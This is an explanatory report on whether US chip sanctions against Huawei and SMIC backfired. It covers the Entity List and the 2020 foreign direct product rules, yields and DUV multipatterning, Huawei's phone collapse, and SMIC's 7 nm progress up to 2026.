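# Huawei, SMIC and whether US chip sanctions on China backfired

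## Chips, sanctions and what backfiring would mean

Huawei is a Chinese technology company, based in Shenzhen, that sells telecom network equipment, smartphones and AI chips. In May 2019 the United States began to cut it off from American technology, and in 2020 it extended the ban to chips made abroad with American tools. Huawei's phone sales collapsed. Then, in August 2023, the company launched a phone whose main processor was made in a Chinese factory, using a level of manufacturing technology that the US government had tried to keep from China. Huawei now also designs Ascend, the leading Chinese line of AI accelerators (chips that train and run AI models).

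Analysts disagree about whether the sanctions backfired. Some hold that American pressure drove China to build a chip industry it would otherwise have built later or never. Others see the chips that industry makes as evidence that China is years behind and paying more for less. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from analysts using "backfired" to mean different things.

### The companies

Huawei's 2024 revenue was $124 billion, according to *Backfire* (Balbontin, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Network infrastructure brought in 43% of this revenue, and phones and other consumer products 39%.

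HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designs the company's chips but does not manufacture them. Before the sanctions, it was among the best chip designers in the world. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with 7-nanometre processors in late 2018. Both designed the processors themselves and paid Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them.

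TSMC manufactures chips to other firms' designs. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024 TSMC had more than 60% of the world's contract chipmaking and 90% at the advanced end. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which the Chinese state partly owns, does the same work in China but is far behind TSMC. Huawei has relied on SMIC since losing TSMC as a supplier. TSMC and SMIC both depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing equipment. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the AI chips that dominate the world market and, like HiSilicon, has no factories of its own.

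### How a chip gets made

Engineers do most chip design with software. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, they design a chip for one factory's process, using technical data the factory supplies, and produce files describing the chip's physical layout. The factory, or "fab", then makes the chips from those files. Because different companies do the two jobs, a government that wants to stop a chip can restrict the design software, the factory's services or the machines inside the factory, and each choice hurts different parties.

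Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 mm across. Workers and robots coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. In a step called lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light onto the wafer through a photomask, which works like a stencil. Etching then removes material wherever the light has opened a gap in the coating. The machine repeats the pattern across the wafer to complete one layer, and a finished chip can take 100 or more such passes, according to ASML. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies.

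The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it is the most important number in this report. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 dies, each working die costs $125 at a yield of 80% and $250 at 40%. At the lower yield, the same factory also makes half as many working chips. Larger dies have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a flaw. This is a problem for AI chips, which are very large.

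The two main types of lithography machine are deep ultraviolet (DUV) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV). DUV machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer patterns in a single exposure. China can buy some DUV machines but no EUV machines. A factory with only DUV machines has to build its finest layers through several exposures or etching steps, called multipatterning, which takes longer and adds chances for error.

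The "7 nm" in "7-nanometre chip" is the process node, a generation of manufacturing. The number once gave the size of the smallest feature, so a 130 nm chip had features 130 nm across. Marketers kept shrinking it after that link had gone, and Stanford University notes that it no longer stands for any physical distance. One measurement is not enough to compare processes, as N+3, SMIC's newest process in mass production, shows. In *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, James (2026) reported on a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, tighter than on 18A, one of Intel's most advanced processes, but SMIC's process lags Intel's by 38% on transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) classes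 the process as 7 nm and found that it still trails its global peers significantly in efficiency.

AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Their logic dies, which do the arithmetic, sit idle when data doesn't reach them fast enough, so designers put stacks of HBM beside them in the same package. Few companies can make HBM, so a country can have plenty of working logic dies and still be short of AI chips.

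### Five outcomes

Leakage means that the denied goods reach the target anyway, through stockpiling, licences, gaps in the rules or smuggling. It is a bigger problem with chips than with chipmaking machines. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that chips are small and made by the million, while the machines are heavy and need expert installation. Substitution means that the target replaces the denied good with a domestic one, whatever its cost or quality. Acceleration is the stronger claim that the target gained a capability sooner than it would have without the denial. A lasting penalty is a gap in yield, cost, volume or performance that remains after the target has adapted. Backfire means that, on some stated measure, the denial left the target stronger or the denier weaker than no denial would have.

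The first four can all happen without the fifth. Suppose a phone maker needs 10 million processors a year and buys them abroad at $50 each. The only chip factory in its home country would be able to make an equivalent processor in year 8 if the sales continued. In year 0, a foreign government bans the sales.

In year 5 the phone maker gets 4 million processors. Smugglers bring in 1 million (leakage), and the domestic factory makes the other 3 million (substitution). The factory has reached that output three years early because the phone maker lent it engineers and guaranteed its orders (acceleration). By year 10 the smuggling has stopped and the factory's production is routine, but it still uses inferior machines and delivers 6 million processors at $90 each, or $540 million in total. Without the ban, the phone maker would have bought 10 million at $50 each, or $500 million in total. This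 gap is no longer closing, so the phone maker faces a lasting penalty. The foreign supplier has sold its spare output to other customers at the old price.

This ban did not backfire on volume, cost or the supplier's sales, though a newspaper could truthfully report that the country had mastered the chip three years ahead of schedule. If the factory had made 12 million processors at $45 each in year 10, the ban would have backfired on volume and cost. If the supplier had found no other buyers, it would be losing $500 million a year, and the ban would have backfired on its sales even though the phone maker was still short of chips.

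### Compared with what, and for whom

To claim that the ban accelerated China's chip industry, or that it backfired, is to compare year 10 with what it would have been without a ban. Nobody can observe that, so both claims rest on a guess about what China would have done anyway, and serious people guess differently.

Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS) notes that a 2015 Chinese government roadmap, which predates the sanctions, already called for domestic advanced immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and firms want self-sufficiency more, but that doesn't mean they will achieve it sooner. He also points to solar cells and electric cars, where China advanced very fast without export controls. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025),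 the historian Chris Miller argued that without the controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more after that, and would likely have become a close second to TSMC in advanced chips. The later steps in this scenario are speculative and assume SMIC would have handled EUV better than Samsung and Intel, but the first is well supported, since the Dutch government did block the sale.

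Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue instead that export controls have spurred China to make its own chipmaking tools, in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026). Despite years of subsidy, Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. Chinese chipmakers had been reluctant to buy local tools, and the three think fear of losing access to foreign ones changed their minds. This explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of the estimated $150 billion of public money China was spending over the same years.

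Assessments of the sanctions also depend on the starting point used to measure SMIC's progress. A commentary in War on the Rocks argued that Huawei's 2023 phone was a poor test of whether the controls adopted in October 2022 had worked, because SMIC could already make 7 nm chips by 2022.

Whether the sanctions backfired also depends on whose strength counts. For Huawei as a firm, the answer depends largely on the division and year one picks. Balbontin makes the boldest case for backfire, noting that Huawei held 34% of the world telecom equipment market in 2024, two percentage points more than in 2018, and now has its own operating system and chips. But Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones, compared with 240 million in 2019, according to CSIS.

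SMIC lost its EUV machines but gained Huawei's orders, which would probably have stayed with TSMC. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic chips to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, a figure that CSIS cites as a sign of localisation. That share can rise because domestic output grows or because imports shrink, so it doesn't show whether China's total supply of AI computing power is growing. In November 2026, *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) described a deepening shortage, with the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

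American suppliers have not all fared alike. Balbontin estimates that they lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Yet CSIS found that the three biggest US makers of chipmaking tools increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. This was most likely because Chinese factories were stocking up before the next round of controls, and those early purchases may reduce later sales.

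### Four measures

The first measure is the node reached, meaning the densest process on which a company makes chips in quantity. Transistor density is a more reliable guide than a process's name. The research group Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips.

Yield and cost are the hardest to judge from outside because chipmakers guard their yields. In 2023 CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* warned that the yield on SMIC's 7 nm wafers could be as low as 15%, though that was a guess made early in the process's life. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei's Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for about $40,000, a buyer gets roughly 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar from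 Nvidia, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Prices are only weak evidence of what chips cost to make, especially when the seller has state support and buyers have few alternatives.

Volume can mean the number of chips or their total computing power, and Huawei trails Nvidia by much more on the second measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, about a quarter as many. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's estimated output is 880,000 units and Nvidia's is 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total.

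The last measure is the gap to the leader in years. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018. SMIC sold its first ones, simple chips for cryptocurrency mining, between July 2021 and July 2022, and its 7 nm phone processor appeared in August 2023. The gap is therefore three, four or five years, depending on which event one counts. The performance gap can also grow while the gap in years stays the same. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, while Nvidia's lead in peak arithmetic speed per chip grows from about 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027.

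### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: the US Commerce Department puts Huawei on its Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods. In July the Dutch government, under American pressure, stops an EUV machine from going to SMIC.
- May and August 2020: Washington extends the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC stops making Huawei's 7 nm chips in September.
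- December 2020: SMIC joins the Entity List.
- October 2022: the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole. Japan and the Netherlands adopt their own controls on tools in 2023.
- August 2023: Huawei launches the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7 nm processor from SMIC.
- December 2024: new American rules cover more chipmaking tools and HBM.
- 2025: Washington bars sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules for China, and lifts the ban in July. Huawei makes about 800,000 Ascend chips over the year, by Epoch AI's estimate.
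- October 2026: Huawei launches the Mate 90 phones. The top model's processor uses "logic folding", Huawei's method of stacking circuits vertically, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.
- November 2026: the Commerce Department issues a rule against remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries, as Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reported.

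## The 2019 listing and the 2020 cut-off from TSMC

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC legally continued making Huawei's chips with American machines for another 16 months. Most of the damage to Huawei's phone business came from two further rules in 2020, which closed the gaps in the 2019 listing.

### The stated ground

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, keeps the Entity List. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, vote on changes to it. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block a removal.

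The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not need a conviction, and in 2019 it had none. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice of the listing, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), gave one example of Huawei's conduct, a 13-count indictment in a federal court in New York. Prosecutors accused Huawei of causing American goods, technology and banking services to reach Iran without the required Treasury licence. They also accused it of conspiring to deceive the Treasury office that enforces the sanctions, and of obstructing investigators.

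The explanation contains nothing about 5G networks, spying or chips, though American officials also had security concerns about Huawei. The notice also listed 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon. BIS did not have to show that each one had done anything wrong. It reasoned that Huawei would otherwise use them to get around the restrictions.

From 16 May 2019, anyone sending Huawei or its listed affiliates an item covered by US export regulations needed a licence, and BIS would presume against granting one. This was a serious threat to Huawei because American companies accounted for a third of its spending in 2019 and 33 of its 92 main suppliers, according to Balbontin. Huawei's new phones also lost Google's apps, which mattered a great deal to buyers outside China.

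### The verdict of November 2026

The criminal case took more than seven years to reach a jury. Prosecutors added trade-secret and racketeering charges, and in July 2025 Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss 13 of the 16 counts, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025). No individual stood trial. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 on an American warrant, but she made a deal with prosecutors in 2021 and they later dropped her case.

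On 24 November 2026 the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of the remaining 12 counts. It had heard more than 60 prosecution witnesses and 15 for the defence (Freifeld 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). Much of the Iran case concerned Skycom, a company that did business there. Prosecutors argued that Huawei owned Skycom outright but told banks it was an independent partner, which helped Huawei obtain billions of dollars in credit and access to the dollar payment system.

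The Iran convictions closely match the ground for the listing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*, the jury convicted Huawei of violating the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the Iran sanctions, and of conspiring to violate it. *US jury convicts Huawei of Iran sanctions violations* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, adds that these convictions fall on the parent company, Huawei Technologies. The committee had needed only reasonable cause to believe the sanctions allegations, and the jury found them proven beyond reasonable doubt. BIS had also cited alleged obstruction, but the jury acquitted Huawei of conspiring to obstruct justice.

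Huawei was put on the list because the committee found its conduct contrary to US national security or foreign policy, a question the jury did not decide. The theft charges concerned commercial secrets such as router source code and antenna designs. No count accused Huawei of spying through the networks it builds, although some headlines mentioned espionage. HiSilicon, the affiliate that matters most for chips, was not one of the convicted companies. The jury also had no reason to consider the rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

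The jury also acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that it had operated as a criminal enterprise. Its lawyer called the acquittal a "profound rejection" of the government's account and plans to appeal the convictions, Sisak and Neumeister (2026) reported in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and the penalties could run to billions of dollars. Neither the verdict nor a successful appeal would take Huawei off the Entity List, because removal requires a unanimous vote by the committee.

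### Why TSMC could keep supplying Huawei

The 2019 listing applied only to items "subject to" the US export regulations. These include all American-made items, wherever in the world they are. Before 2020, a foreign-made item could fall under the regulations in two ways.

The first was through its American content. The seller needed a licence if controlled American parts, materials, software or technology made up more than a set share of the item's value, which was 25% for most goods going to China. Suppose TSMC charged Huawei $50 for a processor containing $2 worth of controlled American materials. The American share would be 4%, far below the limit. TSMC needed American etching and inspection machines to make the processor, but those machines don't count because they stay in the factory.

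The second was the foreign direct product rule, which covered some goods made abroad with American technology even if they contained no American parts. Its older version applied only to narrow classes of goods, such as military and space items and others controlled for national security reasons, and only for certain destinations. It did not cover HiSilicon's phone processors.

TSMC needed no licence to keep supplying Huawei after the 2019 listing. Some American suppliers did get one, a temporary general licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued within days of the listing and kept extending. It let companies keep existing Huawei networks running, support phones that people already owned and carry out security research. BIS explained in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) that it wanted to give companies time to move to other suppliers' equipment.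 As many as a quarter of rural American carriers used Huawei equipment, according to their trade association. The last extension ran to 13 August 2020.

Balbontin counts the temporary licences as part of the year and a half of "breathing room" that Huawei had after the listing. They probably mattered less than continued supply from TSMC, because software updates kept existing phones working but Huawei needed tens of millions of new processors a year to stay in the phone business.

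### The two rules of 2020

After it was put on the Entity List, HiSilicon could still send its designs to TSMC, a foreign manufacturer whose factories were full of American equipment, and get finished chips back. By 2020 BIS saw this as a loophole, and the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, in *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei*, described the resulting rule change as an effort to close it.

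The new rule, which took effect on 15 May 2020, extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips (Federal Register, 2020). A factory outside the United States now needed a licence to send Huawei a chip if it made the chip to a Huawei design using equipment derived from specified American technology.

The equipment condition was very easy to meet. Any machine essential to production counted, including testing equipment, and BIS later said it considered equipment used at any stage of production essential. A machine built in another country also counted if it was the direct product of the specified American technology. HiSilicon couldn't avoid the rule by giving up American design software, because the rule covered chips made in a factory that used such equipment, whether or not the design fell under US regulations.

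Because of the design condition, the May rule still allowed Huawei to replace HiSilicon's processors with ready-made ones from a company such as MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer whose chips TSMC also makes. Those chips came from the same factories and machines as HiSilicon's. HiSilicon would have lost its main business, but Huawei could have kept selling phones.

Companies pointed this out when BIS asked for comments. They also complained that American chipmakers needed a licence to sell to Huawei, while foreign rivals offering similar chips did not. BIS closed the gap on 17 August 2020 by extending the rule to chips from these factories "no matter from whose design" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). The rule now applied whenever Huawei was a party to the sale, or when the chip would go into something that Huawei made, bought or ordered.

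BIS also rejected requests to soften the rule. An industry association wanted it to exempt older kinds of chip, such as radio components made on 28 nm to 130 nm processes, arguing that they mattered much less for security, but BIS wanted to review every transaction. It did agree to consider licences case by case for items that could support only equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G phones, a concession that proved important later. For everything else the presumption of denial remained. The same rule ended the temporary general licence, apart from a permanent exception for security research, and added 38 more affiliates to the list, many of them in Huawei's cloud computing business.

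### One chip through the rules

HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000, the processor for Huawei's top phones of late 2020, for TSMC's 5 nm process, then the most advanced in mass production. Apple's first 5 nm phone processor reached the market at about the same time. Huawei was therefore level with the best in the world on process node when the 2020 US rules cut it off from TSMC.

The table shows when a seller needed an American licence to supply Huawei with a chip. It assumes that foreign chips contained less than 25% American content.

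| Chip | From May 2019 | From 15 May 2020 | From 17 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| HiSilicon design, made abroad with American tools | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Another company's design, made abroad with American tools | No licence | No licence | Licence |

The Kirin 9000 is in the second row of the table. TSMC could freely make and ship a batch that HiSilicon ordered in 2019. It could also ship a batch it started in April 2020, because BIS allowed chips already in production on 15 May to leave until 14 September. A batch started in June needed a licence that BIS would presumably refuse. An April batch still in Taiwan on 15 September also needed a licence.

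Four months is not long for a chip that takes around three months to make. One company asked BIS for six months to allow for a more realistic production cycle, but BIS refused, saying that no other producer had asked.

TSMC complied fully. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that TSMC had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship it any wafers after 14 September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). In October its chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed that shipments had stopped, according to Caixin's *TSMC Won't Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020). Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020) reports that Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple.

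Huawei launched the Mate 40, the first phone with a Kirin 9000, in October 2020. By then TSMC had already shipped its last Kirin 9000.

### The collapse

Huawei had expected the cut-off. AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September* mentioned speculation that it had been acting in advance, and Balbontin traces its preparations for American restrictions back to 2012. It is hard to say how many chips Huawei had stockpiled, but sales give a rough idea of how long they lasted. Balbontin reports that HiSilicon supplied 16% of the world's smartphone processors in the second quarter of 2020, making it the third-largest supplier. Its share reached zero in the second quarter of 2022, seven quarters after TSMC stopped shipping, so HiSilicon was most likely selling from stock for much of that time. The 16% was its highest share ever, which makes the fall look slightly steeper than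 it would from an average year.

Huawei's phone sales went the same way. Its share of world shipments fell from 20% in 2019 to what Balbontin calls "virtually zero".

Part of that fall came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen city government. Honor was shipping more than 70 million phones a year by Huawei's own count, and people kept buying them after the sale, but they no longer counted in Huawei's figures. Without Honor, Huawei's 2019 total would have been roughly 170 million phones instead of 240 million, so the fall to the 30 million it hoped to sell in 2023 was still more than 80%. The sanctions also led to the sale, since Honor could not get chips as part of Huawei.

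After the cut-off, Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Sales of phones and other consumer products roughly halved, partly because they no longer included Honor. Sales to telecom operators fell by only about 7%. Network equipment needs far fewer chips than phones do, so Huawei could protect that business for longer with its stockpile.

The cut-off was also incomplete. In November 2020 the American phone-chip designer Qualcomm said it had a licence to sell Huawei some products, including 4G chips. Intel announced its own licence at about the same time. Both licences fit the exception that BIS had written into the August rule. The licensed sales were leakage as defined earlier, and the US government had approved them. They kept Huawei in the phone business, but with 4G phones when its rivals were selling 5G ones. They also moved some of Huawei's orders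 from Taiwan to American suppliers. During the comment period one company had argued for roughly this outcome, with American chips replacing Huawei's own designs, though BIS did not promise to allow it.

In May 2024, Washington revoked Qualcomm's and Intel's licences to sell to Huawei. Microsoft's licence to supply Windows for Huawei's laptops expired in March 2025. Losing Qualcomm probably hurt Huawei much less in 2024 than it would have in 2021, because SMIC, by then on the Entity List itself, was making Huawei's phone processors.

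The 2020 rules may not have caused all of the collapse. The loss of Google's apps was already hurting Huawei's sales abroad in 2019, and a pandemic and a global chip shortage followed. The best available comparison is Honor, which had the same home market and started out with many of the same engineers and similar phones. The main thing that changed was its owner. After Huawei sold it, Honor could buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek again, and by 2022 it was one of the best-selling phone brands in China. Over the same period Huawei, which was still on the list, almost disappeared from the rankings.

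Honor's case makes it hard to blame the collapse on a weak market or bad products, though it isn't proof on its own, because Huawei had kept the more expensive phones, which needed the most advanced chips. The 2020 rules severely damaged Huawei in less than two years, and no Chinese factory could make up the loss in that time.

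## SMIC's 7-nanometre chip in the Mate 60 Pro

The Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, launched on 29 August 2023, was a 7 nm chip with a built-in 5G modem. SMIC made it without EUV machines, which many people had assumed was impossible. TSMC had made 7 nm chips the same way years earlier, and American rules had mostly left SMIC free to buy the foreign machines it needed to do so.

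### How fine a pattern light can print

A short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For a row of parallel lines it reads:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is about the width of a line. Numerical aperture measures how much light the machine's optics can collect. The k1 factor covers everything else, including the light-sensitive coating, the angle of the light and the design of the mask. Engineers try to lower it, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

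The best DUV machines shine 193 nm light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. At the physical limit, their half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm. Factories can't operate at that limit. *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes* (Raley, Mack and colleagues, 2018) puts the smallest usable pitch at 80 nm, which corresponds to a k1 factor of 0.28 instead of 0.25.

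The EUV machines of that time had an aperture of only 0.33, according to *The High NA EUV exposure tool* by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues. But their wavelength is 14 times shorter, so the half-pitch limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 10.2 nm, or a pitch of about 20 nm.

The densest layers of a 7 nm chip fall between the two limits. Raley and colleagues list these for a typical 7 nm process in 2018, before chipmakers brought in EUV:

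| Layer | Pitch | Method with DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Fins (silicon strips that form the transistors) | 29–30 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Gates (which switch the transistors) | 56–57 nm | Double patterning |
| Contacts (links to the transistors) | about 56–57 nm | Three exposures |
| Finest wires | 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Vias (links between layers of wire) | about 60 nm | Three exposures |

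A DUV machine can't print any of these in a single exposure. An EUV machine could in theory print all of them.

### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest way to space lines less than 80 nm apart is to print twice. The lithography machine prints lines 80 nm apart, and an etching machine cuts them into the wafer. The factory then coats the wafer again and prints a second set of lines, shifted by 40 nm to fall midway between the first. After a second etch, the lines are 40 nm apart.

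The weakness of this method is alignment. If the machine places the second set of lines 3 nm too far to one side, the gaps alternate between 3 nm too wide and 3 nm too narrow. Wires too close together can short-circuit. Using three exposures for contacts and vias means aligning three patterns with one another.

For fins, gates and the finest wires, chipmakers prefer a technique that needs only one exposure to double the number of lines. To make lines 40 nm apart:

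1. The lithography machine prints lines 80 nm apart, and etching transfers them to a layer of temporary material, trimming each to a width of 20 nm. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. A deposition machine covers the whole surface with an even film 20 nm thick, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides, so that each mandrel has a 20 nm wall on its left and another on its right.
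4. A further etch removes the mandrels and leaves the walls, called spacers, standing 40 nm apart.
5. The spacers act as a stencil for etching the pattern into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats the sequence, using the first set of spacers to shape a new set of mandrels. Raley and colleagues printed lines 120 nm apart. The spacing fell to 60 nm after the first round and 30 nm after the second, about the pitch of the fins in a 7 nm chip.

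Since there is no second exposure to align, the two halves of the pattern can't be misaligned with each other. Errors come from variations in the thickness of the film and the width of the mandrels. If a mandrel is 23 nm wide when it should be 20 nm, the gaps alternate between 23 nm and 17 nm.

The technique also produces only long, unbroken parallel lines, but the wires in a chip have to start and stop, so the factory removes pieces of line using extra exposures, each with its own "cut" mask. These cuts bring the alignment problem back, because a misplaced cut can damage the neighbouring line. Raley and colleagues count three DUV exposures for a layer of fine wires, one for the lines and two for the cuts. One EUV exposure could print the lines and the breaks together, although its lines have rougher edges.

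Each added exposure takes up machine time. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) put SMIC's 7 nm process at more than 60 lithography passes per wafer, about 40 of them critical, and assumed that a DUV machine could make 165 passes an hour. At that rate, 60 passes take about 22 minutes, so a machine that never stopped would finish about 2,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needed only 40 passes, it would finish about 3,000.

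It is less clear whether multipatterning also costs more money. An article on SemiWiki, a site for chip engineers, argues from 2021 cost estimates that two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. Patel and colleagues estimated that doing without EUV would raise the cost of lithography on a 5 nm process by 55–60%. Lithography is about 30% of the total cost, so a processed wafer would cost roughly 20% more. Neither calculation includes dies lost to the added steps.

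Lacking EUV machines is not a crippling handicap at 7 nm. Jones (2022) points out in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* that TSMC's first 7 nm process used no EUV. According to CSIS, TSMC was already getting a yield of 76% in early production by 2017. Patel and colleagues say that TSMC raised output to over 100,000 wafers a month with ASML's 1980i, a DUV machine. Intel also made its 7 nm-class chips without EUV, though Dick James of TechInsights notes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the DUV route takes longer and probably lowers yields. TSMC later moved part of its 7 nm production to EUV for greater speed and reliability, which SMIC could not do.

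### The machines SMIC could buy

SMIC was selling 14 nm chips by 2019. This gave it a big head start on 7 nm, because chipmakers reuse most of their equipment from one process to the next. Industry sources told CSIS that more than 90% of the machines for 14 nm chips can sometimes make chips at 10 nm and below.

SMIC had also planned to develop an EUV process with European research centres such as imec in Belgium, until the Dutch government blocked the machines by withholding the export licence. The government needed no new law, because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty countries.

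SMIC continued to use DUV lithography. In March 2020 it was already comparing its N+1 process favourably with other companies' 7 nm processes, though Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, warned readers not to call N+1 a 7 nm process. By then SMIC had also begun work on N+2, the process that later produced the Kirin 9000S. All of this was before the United States put SMIC on the Entity List.

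The listing of SMIC and ten related companies took effect on 18 December 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which aims to put civilian technology to military use, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and companies of concern in China's military industry.

SMIC got much easier terms than Huawei. BIS applied a presumption of denial only to licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and would consider everything else case by case. For 60 of the 77 parties listed in the same notice, the presumption covered every item.

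Very few machines are uniquely required for 10 nm and below. An etching machine used for 7 nm chips can usually be used for 28 nm chips too, so an American supplier could truthfully write on its licence application that the machine had other uses. The Commerce Department often agreed. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. That is the most that could have been sold under those licences, since a licence permits a sale but doesn't show that it happened.

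Some sales didn't need a licence, because BIS had extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei but not to SMIC, and American toolmakers built many of their machines in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to CSIS, after August 2021 the Commerce Department typically denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced factories, but by then SMIC may already have been selling 7 nm chips. EUV equipment was the only thing the listing clearly blocked, and SMIC couldn't get it from the Netherlands anyway.

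Applied Materials, an American company, broke even these loose rules. It makes ion implanters, which fire atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. In 2021 and 2022 it shipped implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The announcement does not name the customer, but Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a note from an American law firm, identifies it as SMIC and counts 56 illegal shipments worth about $126 million.

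Applied Materials settled on 11 February 2026 for about $252 million, twice the value of the goods shipped and the most the law allows. Only one BIS penalty has been larger. Still, the shipments were worth about 0.3% as much as the licences Washington approved for SMIC in six months, so they can't explain much of SMIC's progress.

### The rules of October 2022 and after

On 7 October 2022 BIS replaced its company-by-company approach to chipmaking tools with rules for the whole of China. It banned exports of a narrow set of advanced deposition machines outright. Sellers could not supply any other item covered by US regulations if they knew that the buyer would use it to make logic chips at 16 nm or below, or if they knew that a factory made chips but not whether those chips were advanced. BIS also restricted American citizens and companies from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips,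 even through foreign firms.

The US aimed to push China's chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm. SMIC's advanced lines depended on American spare parts, software updates and engineers, and without them the machines would gradually wear out. In practice the rules made it illegal to ship anything American to SN1 and SN2, the two Shanghai factories where SMIC made its 14 nm and 7 nm chips. SMIC's older factories could keep buying American equipment if they signed a statement about how they would use it.

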